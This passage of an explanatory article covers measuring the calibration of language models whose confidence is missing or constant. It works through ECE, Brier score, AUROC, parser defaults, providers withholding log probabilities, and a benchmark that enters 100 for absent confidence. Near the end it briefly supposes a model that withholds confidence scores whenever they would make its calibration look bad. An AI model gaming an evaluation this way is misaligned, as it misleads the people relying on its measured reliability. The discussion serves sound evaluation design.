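# Evaluating the Calibration of AI Models That Never Express Uncertainty

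## What does a calibration test need, and how can it be missing?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a source of predictions is and how often its predictions come true. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of them. Researchers now test the calibration of large language models because readers who cannot check an answer have little to judge it by except how confident the model appears. The test compares confidence with results, so it needs a confidence value for each answer. Some models never supply one, and others give the same high percentage for almost every answer, which provides the evaluator with little information.

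*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, the share of correct answers among those it gives with confidence *p* is also *p*. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence is no evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated model should get one in ten such answers wrong. The evaluator has to collect many of these answers and count how many are correct.

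Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is separate from calibration. A model that gives 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though three in ten of its answers are wrong. Because its confidence never varies, it lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence values to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their numerical level. A model can have any of these three properties without the others.

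Every calibration test needs a confidence value and a correctness label for each answer. The label usually comes from the task itself, for example from an exam's answer key or the tests that a piece of code must pass. Open-ended writing is harder to label because many different answers are acceptable and the evaluator must first decide what "correct" means. The rest of this section assumes the labels exist and focuses on the confidence value.

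### Four measures, worked through on one model

Take an invented model A, which answers 100 questions and attaches one of two confidence values to each answer.

| Confidence given | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All answers | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% |

The *calibration curve*, also called a reliability diagram, plots the share of correct answers against confidence. Model A has two points, at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). Both lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. A point below the diagonal would indicate overconfidence, and a point above it would indicate underconfidence.

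*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. The evaluator sorts the *N* answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)|$$

For model A this is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.

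The example that gave an ECE of zero is tidier than real data. On a random draw of 100 questions, a model with the same underlying success rates would show an ECE of about 0.04 on average through chance alone. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose model A had been right on all 60 of the answers it gave with 90% confidence and on only 14 of the 40 it gave with 50% confidence, which is again 74 in total. With one bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.12. With all the answers in a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.74, so the ECE is 0.

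The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Model A's 54 right answers at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each and its 6 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 5.4. Each of the 40 answers at 50% contributes 0.25, right or wrong, which adds 10. The score is 15.4 / 100 = 0.154. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score only by giving its true chance of being right. ECE lacks this property, since a model can bring it to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

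*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong answer, with ties counting half; 0.5 means no discrimination. Model A's 74 right and 26 wrong answers form 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,080 of them (54 × 20), the wrong answer does in 120 (20 × 6), and the other 724 are ties. AUROC is therefore (1,080 + 362) / 1,924, or about 0.75. The treatment of ties matters more when a model uses fewer distinct confidence values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense print the formula with a strict "greater than" and no term for ties, which, taken literally, would give model A an AUROC of 0.56.

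AUROC depends only on the order of the values. If model A had given 99% where it gave 90%, and 90% where it gave 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.75, while its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.214 and its Brier score from 0.154 to 0.223.

ECE and the Brier score can also rank real models differently. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* (Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of commercial and open models on 702 multiple-choice questions and measured calibration on 400 of them. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 93.6%, but its ECE of 0.181 was far worse than the 0.023 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Its Brier score was better, at 0.083 compared with 0.115 for Claude Opus 4. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If a model is wrong on only about 6% of questions, overconfidence can account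 for at most about 0.06 of its ECE, so if the 400 questions were roughly as easy as the full set, most of o3's ECE must have come from underconfidence.

### Where a confidence value comes from

A *confidence signal* is any value or behaviour, attached to an individual answer, from which an evaluator can infer the probability the model assigns to that answer being right. The signal can come from three sources.

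*Token probabilities* come from inside the model. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so evaluators often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the single letter may be enough. Evaluators can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of the two words. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the first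 token of the reply. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, token probabilities are the only signal guaranteed to exist, because the model cannot produce text without them. However, the evaluator may not have access to them.

*Stated confidence* is a level of confidence written in the model's output, as a number or in words. Evaluators normally have to ask for it. Diniz and colleagues, for example, sent the model's answer back to it and asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

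The remaining source is the model's *behaviour*: whether it hedges, voices doubt, or declines to answer. The evaluator must decide which phrases count as hedges, and recording only whether the model answered or declined gives two levels of confidence.

Token probabilities, stated percentages and decisions to decline measure different things, so results from one do not carry over to another. A token probability reflects how strongly the model favours one piece of text over the alternatives, which may include other wordings of the same answer. A stated percentage is text the model generates, and the model can habitually give the same figure even when its token probabilities vary. Whether a model declines depends heavily on whether the instructions allow it to.

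The differences can be large even for identical answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recorded token probability and stated confidence on the same rows of data. Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B was right 15.7% of the time, and its ECE was 0.497 by token probability and 0.783 by stated confidence. Across the prompt variants that met the study's inclusion threshold, mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability. Both signals were poorly calibrated for Gemma, but an evaluator who measured only token probability would have badly underestimated how overconfident the model appears to a reader.

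Behaviour is an even less direct measure of a model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested how well confidence predicts whether a model declines to answer. In four models, raw confidence from log probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.09, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A calibrated confidence score did better, at 0.12 to 0.19, but still left most of the variation unexplained. In the same study, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 as given, but fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 after a correction fitted on separate data. So badly calibrated stated confidence may still carry information, provided that it varies.

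No general rule settles which source is better. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, whereas Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares these findings and shows that the apparent winner can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. A calibration result should therefore name the source of the confidence it measures. Good token probabilities don't help someone who reads only the text on the screen.

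### How the value goes missing

A signal is *missing* when no confidence value is available for an answer, and *constant* when the value is the same, or nearly the same, for every answer. Several events can cause either problem, and they leave different traces.

| What happened | What the evaluator finds in the data |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked for confidence | Questions, answers and correctness labels, with no confidence field |
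| The model gave none when asked | A reply in the confidence field with no value in it, such as a refusal or the answer again |
| The model gave a constant | A full field with one number, or nearly one, from top to bottom |
| The model used words with no agreed number | Phrases such as "likely" or "fairly sure" |
| The provider does not expose token probabilities | An error message, or an empty field in every row |
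| Only some answers carry a value | Values in some rows and gaps in others |
| The parser failed to read the value | An empty field beside a raw reply that does contain a value |

**The evaluation may never have asked for confidence.** Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they present the review as an illustration, not a full survey. An evaluator who works from published benchmark results will usually face the same gap. The gap then comes from how the evaluation was run, and the evaluator can fill it by going back and asking the models for their confidence. Prompts can also suppress behavioural signals. Diniz and colleagues used an exam prompt that told each model to return only the letter of its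 choice and to pick one even if unsure. Without their follow-up question about confidence, that instruction would have left them with only letters and no hedging.

**The model was asked for its confidence but gave nothing usable.** *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* treats this as a separate failure that occurs before anyone computes a calibration metric. It distinguishes whether a model produces readable confidence from whether that confidence is calibrated.

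**The model gave a constant.** This case is easy to overlook because no data is missing and every formula runs. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage, whether or not they are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5. A model that alternates between 90%, 95% and 100% is not strictly giving a constant, but a plot of its confidences will still show a few tall bars at the right-hand edge, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

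**The model used words.** "High confidence" varies from answer to answer and so looks like a signal, but no metric can use it until somebody assigns it a number. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a fixed number is too simple: people use such a phrase for a range, perhaps 80 to 100%, and different readers understand it differently. The choice of number also affects the result. Suppose model A had written "high confidence" on its 60 surer answers, of which 54 were right. An evaluator who translates the phrase as 90% finds no gap, but one who translates it as 80% or 100% finds a gap of 10 points, which adds 0.06 to the ECE. Wang, Lam and colleagues instead represent each phrase as a probability distribution, which they fitted to a survey of how radiologists understand it. This keeps the vagueness in the calculation but requires a suitable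 survey.

**The provider does not expose token probabilities.** Most evaluators reach commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which returns only what the provider chooses. In mid-2025, Diniz and colleagues could not calculate token probabilities for some of their models, so they asked every model to state its confidence as a number, to keep the method consistent. Their ECE values therefore describe stated confidence only.

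Access has since narrowed for the newest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 lists log probabilities ("logprobs") among the features that GPT-6 Astra does not support. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs settings from any request in which reasoning effort, the amount of thinking before the answer, is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so token probabilities may still be available for them, but only with reasoning switched off. An evaluator who relies on those probabilities measures the model in a mode that many users will not be using, and the result may not hold when the same model reasons first.

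In July 2025, Google announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In August 2026, a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them for J_Kvt, but a participant in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had reported that version 2.5 stopped as well. Forum posts are weak evidence for a provider's policy, so an evaluator should send a test request before planning a study around either version. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents its interface for requests in OpenAI's format, lists both logprobs settings as "Ignored". Evaluators who run open-weight models on their own machines can read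 the probabilities directly.

Some interfaces return an error when logprobs are unavailable, while others return an empty field. The Gemini user whose requests had worked the day before received error 400 with the message that logprobs "is not supported for this model". Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores most unsupported settings without an error, and the Chinese edition of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, describes the logprobs field of the response as always empty. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that a model that otherwise supplied logprobs returned an empty list when answers were required in a fixed data format. An evaluation script that does not check for empty lists will still run to the end, and the missing data will be noticed only during analysis.

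**Only some answers have a confidence value.** Another user of OpenAI's interface reported in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* that the field was empty on some calls but not others. Runs can also end early. The data behind *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) include runs of 20 models on a set of 500 questions. Seven of those runs were partial, and the shortest covered 114 questions. A shorter run makes the calibration estimate less precise. Gaps that affect some kinds of answers more than others do more harm, because calibration is a property of a set of answers and these gaps change the makeup of the set. Suppose model A's confidence is lost for 20 of its 50% answers, and 16 of them are wrong. The 50% group now holds 20 answers, of which 16 are right. Model A appears underconfident, with an ECE of 0.075, and its accuracy on the scored answers rises from 74% to 87.5%, even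 though the model itself is the same. An evaluator can detect this by comparing accuracy on the answers with a confidence value against accuracy on those without one.

**The parser failed.** The parser is a small program that extracts the number from the model's reply and enters it in the data table. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, the parser first tries to read the whole reply as a number, then looks for a figure after the word "Probability", and finally takes the first number it finds. It turns values outside the range from 0 to 1 into "None", and these drop out of the analysis. A model that replies "85", plainly meaning 85%, therefore has no confidence value. The last rule can also record the wrong number. It would enter "On a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.9" as 0. Parsing losses can be small. The main dataset in *Screen Before You Interpret* has 46,161 scored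 responses from 33 models, and only 13 answers went unparsed. But the loss can fall on a single model if it tends to answer in percentages rather than decimals, and an evaluator can see this only in the raw replies. An evaluator who has kept them can fix the parser and recover the values without querying the model again, unless the parser replaced missing values with a default number, in which case the table doesn't show which values were missing.

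## Why can no calibration curve be drawn without varying confidence?

Suppose an evaluator has checked the parser and the interface settings and still has only answers and correctness labels. Model B, another invented model, answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, but gives no confidence values. The evaluator can't sort its answers by confidence, so the share of right answers at 90%, or any other confidence level, is undefined, and there is no curve to draw. All of the confidence values in this table are compatible with these results.

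| Confidence model B might have had | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on the 80 right answers, 0% on the 20 wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 70% on the other 50 (35 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 100% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0% on the 80 right answers, 100% on the 20 wrong ones | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here, ECE and AUROC can each range from perfect to as bad as possible while accuracy stays at 80%. After 100,000 questions, the evaluator would know model B's accuracy almost exactly but its ECE no better than before. Assumptions narrow the range of possible ECE values only a little. If every question had two options and the model always chose the one it considered more likely, its confidence could never fall below 50%, but its ECE could still be anything from 0 to 0.6.

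An evaluator who reads silence as 100% confidence has picked one row of the table, a choice that the next section examines. A parser can make such a choice without anybody noticing. In the data behind *Screen Before You Interpret*, 980 of the 1,500 confidence values for the open model GPT-oss-120B were a default of 50 that the parser had inserted, and the log contains no case of the model itself giving 50. The model was right on 90% of those 980 questions. Scoring the defaults as if the model had stated a constant confidence of 50 would have added about 0.26 to its ECE, as underconfidence that the model never expressed.

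### A constant signal gives a single point

An evaluator can learn more from a model that always states the same confidence than from one that states none. If a model gives 95% confidence with every answer and is right 60% of the time, its calibration curve shrinks to one point at (0.95, 0.60), 35 percentage points below the diagonal. With 100 answers, the standard error of the accuracy is about 5 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance and the model is overconfident on average.

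That verdict depends on the questions. If the same model got 95% right on an easier set, the point would lie on the diagonal and the model would count as perfectly calibrated, even though its behavior had not changed. Wang, Luo and colleagues observed something similar in Qwen3-8B, an open model, after training meant to improve its calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, two sets of mathematics problems, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

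A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence, so a model that always states the same confidence produces only one point. The evaluator cannot find out whether answers given with 70% confidence would be right less often, because there are none. Constant stated confidence also does not prove that the model treats all questions alike. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models about their confidence in several formats. When the prompt called for a whole number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Another prompt let the models pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model acting on 90% confidence would never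 pass. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. The passes also did not follow the smaller differences among the stated numbers (the rank correlation was −0.07), so neither format can substitute for the other.

### What a constant lacks: Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. With the symbols used here, the result is:

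$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The index *k* runs over the distinct confidence values. Of the *N* answers, *n<sub>k</sub>* have confidence *p<sub>k</sub>*, and a fraction *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* of those are correct. Overall accuracy is *ȳ*.

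*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite the name, zero is the best value. *Resolution* measures how far each confidence group's accuracy is from overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the Brier score. *Uncertainty* depends only on overall accuracy and peaks at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

For a language model, the Brier score's uncertainty term depends on the model's accuracy, because the outcome is whether the model's own answer is right. Two models with different accuracies therefore have different uncertainty terms, and their Brier scores can differ for that reason alone. In weather forecasting, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write, the uncertainty term has nothing to do with forecast quality, since no forecaster controls the weather.

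Model A was right on 54 of 60 answers given at 90% confidence and on 20 of 40 given at 50%. Its reliability is 0 because the accuracy in each group equals the stated confidence. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.74)² + 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.74)² = 0.0384, and uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0.0384 + 0.1924 = 0.154, the Brier score found earlier.

If a model always gives the same confidence, all its answers fall into one group. That group's accuracy is the overall accuracy, so the resolution term is zero whatever that confidence is.

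| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.1924 | 0.154 | 0.20 |
| Always 95%, right 60% of the time | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 | −0.51 |
| Always 60%, right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model B | undefined | undefined | 0.16 | undefined | undefined |

The last column is the Brier skill score, 1 − *BS* / uncertainty, which compares a model with a constant forecast set at the model's own accuracy. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) discusses it as a way of scaling the result. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which is the same as a skill score above zero, and no constant forecast can meet that condition. Switching to another scoring rule does not help,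 because *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way.

Confidence can have high resolution and still be low on right answers and high on wrong ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a perfectly inverted signal has the highest resolution possible. The last set of values imagined for model B, with 0% on every right answer, is such a signal: its resolution is 0.16, equal to the uncertainty, and its reliability term is 1. Anyone who noticed the inversion could get a perfect signal by flipping the values, which would not work if confidence were constant.

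### The limits of rescaling

AUROC has no differences in confidence to measure when every value is the same. The model that always gives 95% has 60 right and 40 wrong answers per 100, which form 2,400 right-wrong pairs, all tied. Ties count half, so AUROC is 0.5, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes as trivial performance. A formula that gave no credit for ties would return 0, as if the model were always more confident in its wrong answers. Confidence that varies at random also has an AUROC of about 0.5, but in that case the evaluator has compared right answers with wrong ones and found no difference. With constant confidence, AUROC is 0.5 regardless of which answers are right, as long as there is at least one right answer and one wrong one.

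Recalibration runs into the same obstacle. Evaluators often correct a model's confidence by fitting a line between stated confidence and the observed chance of being right, both expressed as log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{right}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(p)$$

A well-calibrated model has an intercept *α* of 0 and a slope *β* of 1. To estimate the slope, the evaluator needs at least two different values of *p*, because infinitely many lines pass through one point. For the model that always gives 95%, *α* = 0.41, *β* = 0 and *α* = −2.54, *β* = 1 both reproduce the observed 60% accuracy, so more answers at 95% cannot show which pair is correct. If the model ever gave 70%, the first pair would predict 60% accuracy and the second 16%.

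The evaluator can still move the point by rescaling the stated confidence. Replacing each 95% with 60% lowers the ECE from 0.35 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.3625 to 0.24. Resolution stays at 0 and AUROC at 0.5, because any rescaling gives identical stated values identical outputs. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Cacioli (2026) applies this rule to language models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, concluding that post-hoc rescaling cannot recover information the model never output.

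A large fall in ECE after correction, like the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, is therefore not evidence that the original confidence was informative, because correcting a constant confidence in the same way could lower ECE just as much.

If a model's stated confidence doesn't vary, another measurement is needed to distinguish its answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences classified as positive or negative. They then weighted each possible digit by its token probability, which the written number leaves out, and obtained at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets. Discrimination improved only slightly, with average AUROC rising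 from 0.661 to 0.670, so having many distinct values doesn't guarantee a good signal.

### A good ECE from an empty signal

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) calls the rescaled constant "perfectly calibrated, but barely informative", and *CALIBER* (2026) cites such a case as a reason not to interpret ECE on its own.

A constant confidence level can score well without matching accuracy exactly. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE. In the orthopaedic exam study by Diniz and colleagues, o3 reached 93.6% accuracy. A model with that accuracy that answered "95%" every time would have had an ECE of 0.014, lower than Claude Opus 4's 0.023.

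Training can push a model toward unvarying confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score, and its ECE fell while its AUROC did not rise. The Brier score rewards discrimination, but the model rarely produced low confidence values, so training had few of them to reinforce. The model mostly shifted between a few dominant values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

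Ghosh and colleagues measured the difference between low ECE and high resolution on 842 questions for which they had three confidence signals. The verbal signal came from labels such as "fairly confident", which they converted into probabilities. The internal signal came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The behavioural signal was the level of agreement among ten sampled answers. The last row gives the values for a constant confidence, based on the models' accuracy of 28.15%.

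| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal labels | 0.0366 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.0704 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |
| Constant 28.15% (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 0.2023 |

Ranked by ECE, the constant wins and agreement among samples comes last. The Brier score reverses the order completely. The verbal labels owe their low ECE to clustering near the overall accuracy: in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated verbal confidence never exceeded 50%. They are still better than a constant, with about half the resolution of sample agreement. (The three Murphy terms do not add up exactly to these Brier scores. As Siegert explains, putting forecasts into bins replaces them with bin averages, which have a slightly different score.)

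### When only a few answers differ

Nearly constant confidence is harder to handle than strictly constant confidence, because every formula returns a number that looks like a finding. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 95 right, giving 95% confidence on 98 answers and 50% on the other two. The results then depend on whether those two answers happen to be right.

| The two answers at 50% | Second point on the curve | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Recalibration slope |
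|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | (0.5, 0) | 0.70 | 0.029 | 0.034 | infinite |
| One right, one wrong | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 1.07 |
| Both right | (0.5, 1) | 0.49 | 0.011 | 0.052 | infinite, in the wrong direction |

Two answers determine whether the model's confidence appears to distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers, and whether its Brier score is lower than the 0.0475 earned by a constant 95% confidence. ECE is low in every row and lowest in the middle one, so it does not reveal how much depends on those two answers.

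Cacioli found this pattern in seven small instruction-tuned models that answered 524 trivia questions. In six of them, more than 87% of the readable confidence values were 95% or higher, yet AUROC for the seven ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli attributes these results to the few answers below the ceiling. Cacioli calls the output of two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, a constant because none of their values fell below 50%, but the raw numbers must have varied somewhere above 50%. A constant would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the lowest value among the seven was 0.527.

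These scores carry some signal. *Screen Before You Interpret* compares the AUROC of 20 models on two samples of exam questions and finds a correlation of 0.88, even though most of their stated confidence lies near the top of the scale. Verdicts that depend on the rare low values were less stable. For 90% of the models, the two samples led to the same verdict on whether a confidence threshold of 95 was usable, but at a threshold of 50 this fell to 65%.

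When confidence takes only a few values, a score can depend as much on how the software draws the curve as on the model's answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as the evaluator discards the least confident answers. On SST-2, Qwen3-32B had so few confidence values that an evaluator could discard 23.6% of answers and reach 97.9% accuracy, or discard 39.7% and reach 98.7%, but could not choose a threshold in between. Some evaluation code joins such points with a straight line, as if the evaluator could choose a threshold between them. Across four datasets, a method based on agreement among four sampled answers ranked first of five when the code drew straight lines, with an area under the curve of 0.808, but last when the code drew steps, with 0.683. Token probabilities, which vary continuously, scored 0.723 either way.

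### A failure of validity or of calibration?

Cacioli argues that saturation, where nearly all confidence values sit at the maximum, is a failure of validity, not calibration. On this view, the values do not measure confidence in individual answers, so it is premature to ask how well calibrated they are. The paper supports its validity test with an earlier comparison that its author has since withdrawn, in *Screen Before You Interpret*, because it rested on a circular argument and a scoring error. If the confidence value never changes, the argument does not need that support, since zero resolution follows from arithmetic. A system that passes doubtful answers to a human needs some confidence values to be lower than others, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy does not identify which answers to pass on.

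However, calibration is still defined when confidence is constant. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level that occurs, and here there is only one. If a model shows "95%" beside every answer and 40% of the answers are wrong, its stated confidence is 35 points too high. This is an ordinary calibration error, and an evaluator who only labels the model "invalid" fails to report the overconfidence, which matters most to people reading its answers.

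A saturated confidence signal can still carry some information. When Cacioli averaged seven models' stated confidence on each question, the average correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the models hold information they do not express. But the average is computed from their stated confidence, so the models must have expressed some of that information, even if each one expressed too little to be useful on its own.

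## Does an answer without a hedge count as a claim of certainty?

Model B gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, all without confidence levels or hedges such as "probably" or "I think". An evaluator can interpret an answer like this in two ways. On the *no-information reading*, the answer doesn't indicate how confident the model is, so the evaluator leaves the confidence field empty. On the *full-confidence reading*, a speaker with doubts would have mentioned them, so an answer without a hedge is a claim of certainty and the evaluator enters 100%.

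### What follows from entering 100%

If every answer is assigned a confidence of 1, all the answers fall into one group with a mean confidence of 1. The ECE is then 1 − *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy. In the Brier score, each right answer contributes (1 − 1)² = 0 and each wrong answer contributes (1 − 0)² = 1, so the average is also 1 − *a*. Both scores equal the error rate, which is 0.20 for model B.

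The Brier skill score is 1 − 1/*a*, which is −0.25 for model B and negative for any model that makes at least one mistake.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, breaks down altogether:

$$LS = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

A wrong answer at 100% confidence contributes −ln 0, which is infinite, so one error in a million answers makes the whole score infinite. Software can avoid this by capping confidence just below 100%, but the score then depends on the cap. Model B scores 3.22 if the cap leaves a 10⁻⁷ chance of error and 6.91 if it leaves 10⁻¹⁵.

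Under the full-confidence reading, only a model that makes no errors is calibrated. For a model that never hedges, calibration error is one minus accuracy, so a results table with a column for each reports the same finding twice.

Comparing silent models with models that state their confidence is worse, because the result depends on how hard the questions are. A silent model that gets 97% right on an easy test has an ECE of 0.03, slightly better than the ECE of about 0.04 that the well-calibrated model A would get on 100 questions through chance alone. On a test where the silent model gets 10% right, its ECE is 0.90.

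### A benchmark that enters 100

At least one well-known benchmark scores an answer given without a confidence score as fully confident. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tested models on 2,500 very difficult academic questions, prompting them for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100% on each. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared each answer with the correct one and copied out the confidence score. Its instructions for the confidence field end with "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available."

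The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own implementation of the benchmark, and its documentation page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, contains the same instruction. Neither the paper nor the documentation gives the number of answers the judge applied it to. The number may be small, since the prompt asks for a confidence score in a fixed format. But an inserted 100 is hard to identify afterwards. The institute's scorer returns a correctness label and a number from 0 to 100, and the documentation mentions no flag for numbers the judge supplied.

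Inserting even a few confidence values can inflate the measured calibration error. Phan and colleagues report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 10 right. It states 30% confidence on 90 of them, of which 9 are right, and states no confidence on the other 10, of which 1 is right. On the 90 answers with a stated confidence, the calibration error is 20 points. If the judge enters 100% for the other 10, the RMS error rises to 34 points. About 14 of those 34 points would then come from the grading instruction.

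Taken literally, the judge's instructions also count an admission of ignorance as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. If a reply contains no final answer, the judge must record the answer as "None" and mark the reply wrong, because "None" doesn't match the correct answer. A model that writes "I don't know" may well leave out a confidence score too, in which case the judge enters 100.

Entering 100 for a missing confidence score has a practical benefit. If the evaluator dropped those answers instead, a model could improve its calibration result by leaving out the score whenever it was likely to look bad. The rule removes that advantage on a test like this one, where the models in the original paper got only about 3% to 13% of the questions right, so entering 100 usually worsens the result. On an easy test, the same rule would reward models for leaving out the score. The penalty therefore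 depends on the difficulty of the benchmark and gives no reason to think that an answer without a hedge expresses certainty.

### What a speaker needs in order to assert something

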